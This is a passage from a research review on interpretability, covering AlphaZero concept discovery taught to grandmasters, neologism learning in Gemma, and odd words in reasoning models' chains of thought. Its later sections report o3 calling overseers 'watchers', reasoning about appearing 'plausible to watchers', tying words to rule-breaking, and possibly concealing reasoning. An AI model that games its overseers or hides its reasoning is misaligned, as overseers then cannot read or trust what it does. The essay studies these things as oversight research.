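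Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable parts, with the long-term aim of understanding them fully. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

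Writing a paragraph about every activation takes too much computation for continuous monitoring. A natural language autoencoder produces about 500 tokens for each token it examines, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to examine every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This made descriptions of longer fabricated passages more informative, but it hid a secret word that was detectable mainly at one point in the conversation. A linear probe needs little enough computation to check every token, but someone must understand a newly discovered concept well enough to label examples of it before a probe can monitor it.

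## Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

People can learn to recognise something from examples before anyone has described it. Chess players often train this way. A coach sets several puzzles on one theme, such as giving up a piece for an attack, and the student learns to spot the theme in new positions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles to teach four grandmasters concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. The concepts had no names, and the researchers did not know in advance what they would be.

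AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. For any position, its network produces a probability for each possible move, called the *policy*, and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to explore possible continuations and choose a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human chess concepts in the network's activations. They started from human concepts, so their method could not find concepts in the network that humans lack, which Schut's group was looking for.

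### From rejected lines to a direction

The researchers began by collecting positions where such knowledge might matter. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut's doctoral thesis (2025), explains that AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself from a variety of openings. The researchers then compared two versions from late in its training. One was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, so it should score about 61% against the other. They kept 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves and the difference mattered according to the stronger version's evaluation. These positions were likely to reveal anything the program had learned late in its training.

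For each position, the search provides the line of play that AlphaZero chose and other lines that it examined and rated lower. If the program chose its line because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the others. The researchers therefore looked for a direction v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that vᵀzₜ⁺ ≥ vᵀzₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

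Here zₜ⁺ is the activation t moves into the chosen line, and zₜ,ⱼ⁻ is the activation at the same depth in a rejected line that branched off at move j. T is the length of the line, and J is the latest branching point. Each inequality requires the direction v to be at least as active in the chosen line as in the rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. This reflects the group's definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

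Sometimes a player chooses a line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reverse the inequality in such cases. They also ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it may have chosen between those at random. (As printed, the problem has the useless solution v = 0, so the version they ran presumably required some minimum difference.)

Finding a direction that satisfies the inequalities proves very little by itself. The researchers searched in two layers, each with 16,384 numbers per activation, and a single position provides far fewer inequalities than that. Some direction will therefore nearly always satisfy them, even if it means nothing in any other position. Schut and colleagues expected this, and noted that many of their directions would represent known ideas or apply to only one position. The case for new concepts depends on how they then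 filtered the directions.

The researchers had first tested the method on known concepts. For a standard set of strategic themes, the directions they found in the last layer of the network's main body satisfied 92% of the inequalities for held-out positions. Steering AlphaZero along these directions helped it find more of the solutions to puzzles on the same themes, and the directions that had done best on held-out positions helped most. The method can therefore find directions that AlphaZero uses. But the steering test covered only known themes, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses any particular new direction.

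### Teaching another network first

If a concept is useful knowledge, it should be teachable, so the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it. For each direction, they collected other positions, called *prototypes*, in which the direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student needed to understand chess but presumably not the concept, so they picked the latest version that agreed with the finished program about the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

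The student then learned to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes, by minimising

Σₓ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where π stands for the policy and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. To test the student, the researchers counted how often it chose the teacher's move in the remaining prototypes.

Studying any of a stronger player's moves might help, so for comparison the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again using AlphaZero's moves as the answers. The students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they did as well on it as AlphaZero had after tens or hundreds of thousands of further training steps.

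The students trained on prototypes also did better than the others on *random* positions, which has no obvious explanation if the prototypes taught only one specific concept. The prototypes may be better teaching material than random positions, perhaps because each one contains a clear plan. The control therefore shows that the prototypes teach something useful, but it is weaker evidence that they teach the concept the researchers chose them for.

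This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student rather than to students failing to learn. They don't report how many concepts a student tried to learn without success.

### Comparing the program's games with human games

A teachable concept may not be new to people. To look for new ones, the researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one of the two layers, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those from the human games (728 independent directions against 730), so the activations for AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something extra.

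For each set of games, a standard technique called singular value decomposition produces a list of basis directions, from which one can try to rebuild a concept. The *novelty score* of a concept v compares how well this works with each list:

min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The h's are k basis directions from human games, and the a's are k from AlphaZero's games. The first term is the error left by the best combination of the human directions, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's. If the errors were 0.40 and 0.35, the score would be 0.05, and the positive sign would mean that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed a further 27.1%.

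The score measures novelty against games, but the claim is about what people know. Grandmasters understand many ideas that they rarely play because the resulting positions are risky or exhausting, and such ideas could look new by this measure. The comparison also favors AlphaZero's games because every candidate came from them. The basis from those games may therefore describe a candidate slightly better even if the idea is familiar. Scoring directions for well-known concepts in the same way would show how large this advantage is.

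If each of the 3,974 positions gave one direction in each of the two layers, about 140 directions would have survived both filters. The group tested 13 concepts on people, which fits Schut's remark that they tested only 10% of their concepts this way.

### Four grandmasters

In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues name the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world title of some kind. Kramnik had also co-authored the study by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well.

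Each grandmaster began with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers decided at random which puzzles to use before the lesson and which to use after it. They never told the participants which concept a puzzle illustrated. The published version gives the number of puzzles that each grandmaster solved:

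| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

In the preprint, the fourth grandmaster's final score was 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The gains were only five, three, two and one extra puzzles, though they look large as percentages. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

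### One concept learned and one not

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on one concept before the lesson and two of four after it. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further forward, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in that Black's pawn has advanced one square, which leaves Black's king slightly exposed.

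That small weakness lets White give up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together, and then go on developing the other pieces. White is better after this sacrifice, but would lose if the pawn were still on its old square. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push one of the pawns shielding White's king. Players normally avoid exposing the king like this, but here the push opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed this idea too. In the new puzzles, the grandmaster found a bishop move that would force a black rook into a passive position, and another that prevented an important pawn advance.

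Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's plans, though they acknowledge that it is not clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. Strong players know every ingredient, but the combination and the positions in which AlphaZero used it surprised the grandmaster. Unlike a word, this concept may consist largely of knowing *when* a familiar idea applies.

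Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. In the first puzzle, White was a pawn down, and the grandmaster correctly chose to advance a pawn on the side of the board where Black's king stood. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained it well, noting that Black had no active moves and that White was in no hurry. In a later puzzle, AlphaZero again made no attempt to win back the material and advanced a pawn at the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero searched further and found that the rook would be badly placed on its new square.

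The grandmaster could explain the plan in one position but did not apply it in the next. With the first concept, a grandmaster found new moves even though nobody could say precisely what the examples shared. These are single cases, but they suggest that in people, as in tools that describe a model's activations, a good explanation can exist without a usable concept, and vice versa.

### Whether the grandmasters learned these concepts

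Participants improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But given their own counts of rises and falls and the total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than about seven.

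That could still be more than luck. A cruder test that counts only the eight rises and two falls gives weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Schut and colleagues regard the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the 13 concepts, namely that the right moves in these puzzles tend to be strange and slow. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in random positions, as the control students did, but the study had no such group. Schut acknowledges that the study also didn't test participants on concepts they hadn't studied. She doubts that general learning explains much of the improvement, because top players already work extensively with chess programs, but adds that such learning would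 be a useful result anyway.

Someone who wants to know whether people can learn a particular concept from a machine needs to distinguish that from general improvement at chess, though a player would be satisfied with either. The participants had studied different concepts, so an easy test would have been to have each of them also solve puzzles from another's set. If they had improved just as much on those, the specific examples would not have mattered.

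The scoring is also a problem, because a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and some positions may have had other good moves. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also marked a right move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. Schut also reports that in the last phase the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. The scores may therefore understate how much they had noticed. An independent measure, such as how much each chosen move worsened the player's position, would distinguish another good move from a blunder.

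The puzzles also didn't test whether players could recognise when a concept does not apply, because the researchers had selected only positions where one did. A player who had just become more inclined to choose surprising moves could do well on this test but badly in real games. Adding ordinary positions, where the natural move is best, would reveal this.

The grandmasters' comments are the best evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar, because they don't depend on the novelty score. The grandmasters called some moves "something new" and "not natural", and found one idea "hard to spot" even after they had seen the answer. Players this strong are hard to surprise, but they were reacting to particular moves, and a surprising move can come from deeper calculation rather than an unfamiliar concept. They had also solved a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson, so their existing knowledge was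 enough for some puzzles.

### Partial meaning from known concepts

Examples can teach a concept without defining it. To learn more about what AlphaZero's concepts mean, the researchers linked them to ones that people had already labelled. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, through its connections with "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth".

The method assumes that related concepts tend to be present in the same positions. If s_c(x) is the strength of AlphaZero's concept c in position x, the researchers fitted

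s_c(x) ≈ Σₖ βₖsₖ(x)

where each sₖ is the strength of a labelled concept, such as king safety. For a concept that unfolds over several moves, they added up its strength along AlphaZero's chosen line. They drew a link wherever the weight βₖ was statistically significant at the 5% level. Then they ran the calculation the other way round, predicting the labelled concepts from AlphaZero's, so a link can run in either direction.

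The concept behind the bishop puzzle was strongly linked to recapturing pieces and to space, the area that a player's pawns control. The concept that the grandmaster failed to learn was linked positively to active rooks and negatively to king safety. This fits AlphaZero's tendency to push pawns that would normally protect its king.

The complete graph contains 180,609 links, or 29% of all possible ones. At the 5% significance level, chance alone could produce up to about 31,000. With so many links, a link between two concepts is not very informative by itself, and the researchers interpret only the strongest ones.

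They also tested whether the links between concepts are meaningful. They trained a student network on one concept and measured its progress on five linked concepts and five unlinked ones. Because some concepts are easier than others, they subtracted the progress of a student trained on random positions. In the two cases shown, the student improved significantly more on the linked concepts. This also eases the earlier doubt about the prototypes, since a general improvement at chess would be less likely to favour the linked concepts.

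A list of links doesn't define a concept. Nobody who knew only that a concept involved space and recapturing would think of moving a bishop forward so that a pawn could chase it back. The links are also all to concepts that people already have, so they can show roughly which of these a new concept is related to, but not what sets it apart from them. The grandmasters had to rely on the examples to learn the difference.

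### Beyond chess

Schut's thesis leaves other domains to future work. The LessWrong forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects the study to overseeing AI systems. It groups the study with research that uses contrasting pairs of texts to find directions in language models, and cites Collin Burns's argument that searching without labels should still work on superhuman systems.

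In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of network, a transformer, which is the type behind most language models. It plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift toward "alien representations". It could also mean that the deeper layers had discarded information that was no longer needed, or had stored it in a form the detectors could not read. Low accuracy on human concepts doesn't show what the network uses in their place, which Schut's method is meant to identify.

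To apply the method to a language model, researchers would need substitutes for several things that chess provides. AlphaZero's search supplies better and worse lines of play without human labels, and the results of games show that its judgement is good. Most language model tasks have no comparable measure. A reward model could rank a language model's answers, but a concept found that way might involve exploiting the reward model's flaws, like the planted objective in Anthropic's auditing exercise. Mathematics and programming come closest to chess, because a proof checker or a set of tests can separate successes from failures.

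The study also relied on grandmasters being close enough to the program's level to learn from a few examples. Schut and colleagues chose them for this reason, and suggest that other learners may need different teaching methods. A language model covers so many subjects that no small group of experts is near the frontier in all of them. For an unfamiliar concept, researchers might not even know which experts to ask.

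Oversight also needs a different measure of success. A grandmaster who chooses AlphaZero's move has both predicted the program's choice and adopted it, and in chess both are desirable. An overseer must be able to predict what a language model will do without coming to agree with it. If people who studied a model's examples began to make the same choices as the model, they might have understood it or been persuaded by it. A version of the grandmaster study for oversight would therefore need to ask participants, for each new case, both what the model will do and whether it should do it.

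## New words for model concepts, and odd words that models use themselves

Once people can recognise a concept from examples, they can name it and use the name in sentences. Researchers can teach a language model a new word in much the same way, then ask the model what the word means. Models also pick up unusual vocabulary that nobody meant to teach them. Some use ordinary words in unfamiliar senses when they write out their reasoning, and researchers have to work out the meanings from examples.

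### Adding one word to a frozen model

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. In *neologism learning*, researchers add a new token and train only its embedding on examples of a concept, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new token is absent. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Google's small model Gemma-3-4B.

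To teach Gemma a word for flattery, they took a question and added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. They paired each request x with a flattering reply y⁺ and one of the model's usual replies y⁻. Let

r(y) = ln [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where p₀ is the probability of a reply before training and p its probability now. Training minimises

−ln σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − ln σ(β r(y⁺))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term makes the word favour the flattering reply over the usual one, and the second makes the flattering reply more probable than it was at the start. (The paper prints one sign differently, apparently by mistake.)

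They trained words for seven concepts: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. For each concept, a stronger model wrote three replies to each of 700 questions, following an instruction such as to flatter the user as much as possible. Each new word's embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, "accurate" or "single".

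On 100 other questions, they measured how much each word closed the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the example answers. For one concept, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The word for this concept closed 98% of the gap, bringing answers to about two sentences. The average over the seven concepts was 92%. A simpler version of the training, which only made the example answers more probable, averaged 70%.

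A new word should also work in sentences it wasn't trained on. For five of the concepts, words trained on a single phrase closed 75% of the gap when the researchers reworded the request, and 52% when they asked for two concepts at once. Training on sixteen phrases, including some with "not", raised these figures to 96% and 76%. So the new words can be combined with others to some extent, but they work less reliably that way than alone.

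Stronger models can learn such a word from examples in the prompt, without any training. Given ten examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% of the gap on the same five concepts, while Gemma closed only 46%. Changing the embedding matters most for a model that can't work out the concept from a few examples.

### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma never saw definitions of the new words, but it could often describe them. It described the answers associated with the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues call this *self-verbalization*. They asked Gemma for synonyms and asked it twelve open questions about how it would respond to a request containing the word. Gemini-2.5-Flash then compared the replies with those Gemma gave without the word, and condensed them into one long instruction.

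A model can make up a definition, so the researchers check each one with *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the long description and measure whether the answers change in the same way as they do with the new word.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
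| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average share of the gap closed | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the words, but Gemma's accounts of itself may not be the only reason. Its replies to the questions were also examples of the behaviour. The researchers suspect that Gemini identified the habit of writing "like" from how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies, not from what Gemma said about itself. It could have identified flattery in the same way. One test would be to have Gemini write a description from Gemma's answers to unrelated questions that contained the new word. If that description worked equally well, asking Gemma about itself would have added nothing.

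A high score also doesn't mean that the description produces the same behaviour. The description of wrong answers scored 127%, so it produced answers that the judge considered more wrong than the examples. But it was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word, a string of characters or a few misspelled fragments, whereas the examples came from an instruction to give factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. Someone who relied on the description would expect nonsense and could be unprepared for fluent answers that are false.

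The synonyms seem to partly reflect the starting words. The words for wrong answers and for frequent "like" both started as copies of "single". Gemma offered "small", "tiny" and "little" as synonyms for the first, and "solitary" and "lone" for the second. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Researchers could train the same word from several starting points and keep only the synonyms that recur, much as they compare sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds.

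### Synonyms that only machines understand

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its synonyms included "no", "lack" and "absence". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later account of the work, the team thought "lack" was a failure until they tried it.

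Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it wrote "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The phrase also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. According to the later account, asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone, so in that respect "lack" described the examples better than the researchers' own label.

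Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, meaning that it seems odd or unrelated to people but reliably produces the behaviour in a model. Asking for a "record" answer left the length unchanged, so the effect isn't just a reaction to any strange request. But both models come from Google, so the result doesn't show that models from other companies would respond to "lack" in the same way.

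Plug-in evaluation cannot tell a machine-only synonym from a real explanation, because it tests the explanation only on a model. A person told that a unit means "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it makes answers short, and an investigator might even conclude that the model was withholding information. Natural language autoencoders and automated descriptions of features have a similar weakness when only a model checks them.

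Researchers could also show human readers the description and two answers to the same question, and ask which answer came from the prompt with the new word. "Lack" would probably fail this test while passing plug-in evaluation. It could still be a useful name once people had seen enough examples, but they would then be learning its meaning from the examples rather than from the word itself.

### Letting the model define the concept

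People chose almost all of these concepts beforehand, and "short" and "flattering" already have names. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a concept that comes from the model itself. They had an older Gemma model answer each question several times and score its own answers. They then trained a new word on the highest-scoring answers, with the lowest-scoring ones as the contrast, so the word stood for whatever Gemma rated as good.

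A request for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, in this new sense, produced effusive writing. A request for an extremely "not good" one produced a refusal on safety grounds, although the training had never included "not". Refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-scored answers. Across 50 answers to each request, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "good" and 3.2 for "not good". The difference is small, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4. Sorting the answers by score would also have shown that refusals scored low, so the new word would be more valuable for a preference that is hard to see that way.

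The 2025 study included a harder concept of this kind, "likely", for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define the concept in a sentence, but can't easily tell which answers fit it. An answer qualified as a training example if its average log-probability per byte was at least 0.03 higher than the reference answer's. If both answers are 500 bytes long, a gap of 0.03 makes one over three million times as probable as the other (e¹⁵), though a reader might see little difference between them.

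The researchers trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. When they used the new word to ask for a "likely" answer, 66.7% of the answers met the criterion, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When they asked for all three concepts at once, a combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples.

The model may have learned mostly that short answers tend to be more probable. Requests for "likely" answers produced short ones 63% of the time, and the word for "short" made answers more probable 72% of the time, slightly more often than "likely" did. Hewitt and colleagues argue that brevity can't be the whole explanation, because only 4% of the answers were short when they asked for "likely" and "numerical" together. But only 24% of those answers were more probable, so "likely" lost most of its effect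 when it couldn't make answers short. The comparison with examples in the prompt is better evidence for their view, because the examples made answers short 92% of the time but more probable only 52% of the time.

Researchers could start from a discovered unit, such as a feature, and use its activity to choose the examples. They would sample many answers to each question, record how active the feature was in each one, and train a word on the answers with the most and least activity. They should match these answers for length and other obvious properties, given what happened with "likely". They could then check whether the word activates the feature, whether steering along the feature changes the answers in the same way as the word, and whether the model's description of the word also activates the feature and changes the answers that way. This method would miss a feature that affects the model's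 reasoning but leaves no trace in its answers.

Hewitt and colleagues also suggest training a word on text that has no apparent meaning for people. Other researchers have found that such text can pass a concept from one model to another of the same family. The trained word might let the model say what the text conveys, but this is uncertain because nobody yet knows when self-verbalization works. According to the later account of the work, it may work less well for concepts that don't depend on particular words. Many unnamed concepts may be of that kind.

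### Odd words in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, so nothing directly encourages the steps to remain readable. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used some words far more often than people do, and in unfamiliar ways.

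They found these words by comparing each word's frequency in o3's reasoning with its frequency in ordinary web text. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), a LessWrong forum post, cites the figures for "marinade", which was 8,344 times as frequent as in normal text when o3 worked on science questions and 6,943 times as frequent in tests of its alignment. A comment on a later forum post, *The unintelligibility is ours*, gives a ratio of up to 60,000 for "overshadow".

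Such ratios are large partly because the words are rare. If a word makes up one in ten million words on the web, 8,344 times that rate is one word in about 1,200, which is still remarkable for "marinade" in a discussion of science. Like the search for recurring units in speech or whale song, the method needs no labels, and it has a natural baseline. But it finds only words whose frequency changes, so it would miss an ordinary word that acquired a new meaning and kept its usual frequency.

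How often a word appears doesn't show what it means, so the researchers also read the words in context. According to the news site The Decoder, "watchers" usually meant human overseers, while "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with breaking rules. The meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" shifted from one use to another, often in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions". Some of the words are therefore much easier for people to understand than others. Most readers can guess what "watchers" means when o3 writes "we also want to appear plausible to watchers", an example that 1a3orn quotes, but nobody has offered a comparable reading of "marinade".

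### How the meanings changed during training

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, tracks some of these words through the part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The article uses five test scenarios, in which o3 might have to decide, for example, whether to falsify a log. At each checkpoint, it records how often a term appeared and whether the term referred to something outside the scenario, such as a person or program that might be grading the model.

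Early in training, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". As training continued, it used them more often, and more often to refer to oversight or grading outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that finding these terms took extensive reading, whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" were easy to spot. A word with a plausible ordinary meaning is harder to notice than an absurd one, and is probably more misleading to an overseer.

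o3 used "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety research or testing. Across the five scenarios it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* gives the highest rate as 0.35 per 1,000 tokens. The evaluation organisation METR noticed a similar habit in GPT-5, which sometimes recognised that it was in a test but attributed the test to Redwood. That looks like a factual error, but the name could also have become a general term, as "hoover" did in British English.

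These observations show a pattern in how o3 uses the word "watchers", but they don't show that the word affects what the model does next, or that o3 would reason differently if it wrote "graders" instead. The evidence is therefore comparable to a description of a feature based on the texts where it is most active.

### What each explanation predicts

The Decoder reports that the 2025 study interprets the odd vocabulary as an internal shorthand. 1a3orn gives six possible explanations, and different ones could be right for different words or at different times.

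| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Removing the words does serious harm to performance, and their frequencies follow a version of Zipf's law |
| By-products of training | Removing the words does little or no harm |
| Filler that interrupts a repetitive line of thought | The words come in long runs, and removing them does some harm |
| Deliberate concealment | The words are more common when people are likely to check the reasoning |
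| Random drift | Penalising unusual language doesn't reduce performance |
| Conflict between learned habits | The words appear on unusual questions and don't greatly increase during training |

By-products can arise because reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including parts that did not contribute to the success. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. In a comment on the post, Schoen cites a Meta report on one of its models, in which nonsense first declined during training and later increased when some successful attempts happened to contain it.

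The prediction about Zipf's law is of little use, since even random typing can satisfy the law. The word "marinade" was slightly more common in science questions than in alignment tests, which counts against concealment and makes it unlikely that the word refers to anything specific to oversight. It could refer to something about reasoning in general, or have no meaning.

A word may also have a *stable private sense*, which is compatible with several rows of the table. For example, "watchers" could have drifted into its new sense by accident and still have a consistent meaning. Such a word should appear in one kind of situation and not in others, and replacing it with a plain translation should leave the model's later steps much the same.

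### Whether shorthand saves tokens

Developers often penalise long reasoning to save computation, which might lead a model to develop abbreviations. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines how DeepSeek V3.2, an open model trained with such a penalty, reasoned through puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the reasoning went on, the model left out verbs and spaces and shortened the names, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish".

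But the model reads and writes tokens, not letters. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while the abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" take two each. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the names written out. The post concludes that the model was imitating the way people write hurried notes. It also describes Chinese characters that made no sense but sounded the same as the right ones, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from human text.

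This is good evidence that these abbreviations don't save tokens, but it concerns a different model and doesn't rule out savings elsewhere, such as from the missing verbs. o3's repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions" don't fit well with any theory of efficient shorthand, because repeating a word several times in a row uses more tokens. According to another comment on the post, apparently by someone who co-wrote the 2025 study, these long repetitions came almost entirely from the later safety training. Before that stage, o3's words had already changed their meanings, but its reasoning was much less repetitive. The changed meanings and the repetition therefore probably need separate explanations.

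### Removing the words

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 and two other open models often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that removing the unreadable parts considerably reduced performance in Jose's experiments, and takes this to mean that the text is useful to the model.

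A model that has always reasoned with certain words may do worse without them simply because the gaps are unfamiliar, which weakens the inference. Jose raised this difficulty himself in a comment on 1a3orn's post, where he favoured a version of the by-product explanation. He suggested that the tokens might be useful because they give the network more steps of computation, regardless of their meaning. Replacing them with the same number of neutral tokens would help to separate the effect of their content from that of the extra computation.

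The amount of unreadable text may also depend on how a company runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated Jose's test of R1 on science questions with the same code but a different hosting provider. The average illegibility score was 2.30, down from 4.30 in the original test. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the strange language may therefore have come from the provider's software rather than from anything R1 learned.

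### Whether training invents private language

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models to solve school mathematics problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating written solutions, with five random seeds each. They then cut off the models' reasoning at various points and had other models guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. They considered the reasoning more legible the easier it was to guess the answer.

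For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than imitation did, even at similar accuracy. This reasoning was also less legible to models from other runs that differed only in the random seed. This suggests that the language drifted differently in each run, so a glossary for one model might not work for a model from another run. Qwen showed almost no loss of legibility. It could already solve many of the problems, and reinforcement learning mostly taught it to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning.

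The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Difficulty guessing an answer also doesn't show that any word changed meaning. In one example, a trained Llama model seemed to confuse the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which might be a new use of words or just bad reasoning. Sullivan and Koller also prove that rewarding only final answers allows unlimited drift, and that limiting drift limits the achievable reward. But their measure of drift also increases when a model merely becomes more certain of its answers, so the proof doesn't show that odd vocabulary is necessary for good performance.

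Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of open models. When developers trained models that lacked the habit on written reasoning from other models, 13 of 14 adopted the word. Reinforcement learning rarely taught it in the cases studied, contrary to what many people have assumed. In 17 of 18 cases where reinforcement learning started from a model that lacked the habit, "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18.

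If odd words spread in the same way, their appearance in several models from one company may not be independent evidence that they are useful. Comments on *The unintelligibility is ours* note that "marinade" and "illusions" also appear in GPT-5's reasoning, and suggest that OpenAI trained later models partly on o3's reasoning. The suggestion about training is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the training data.

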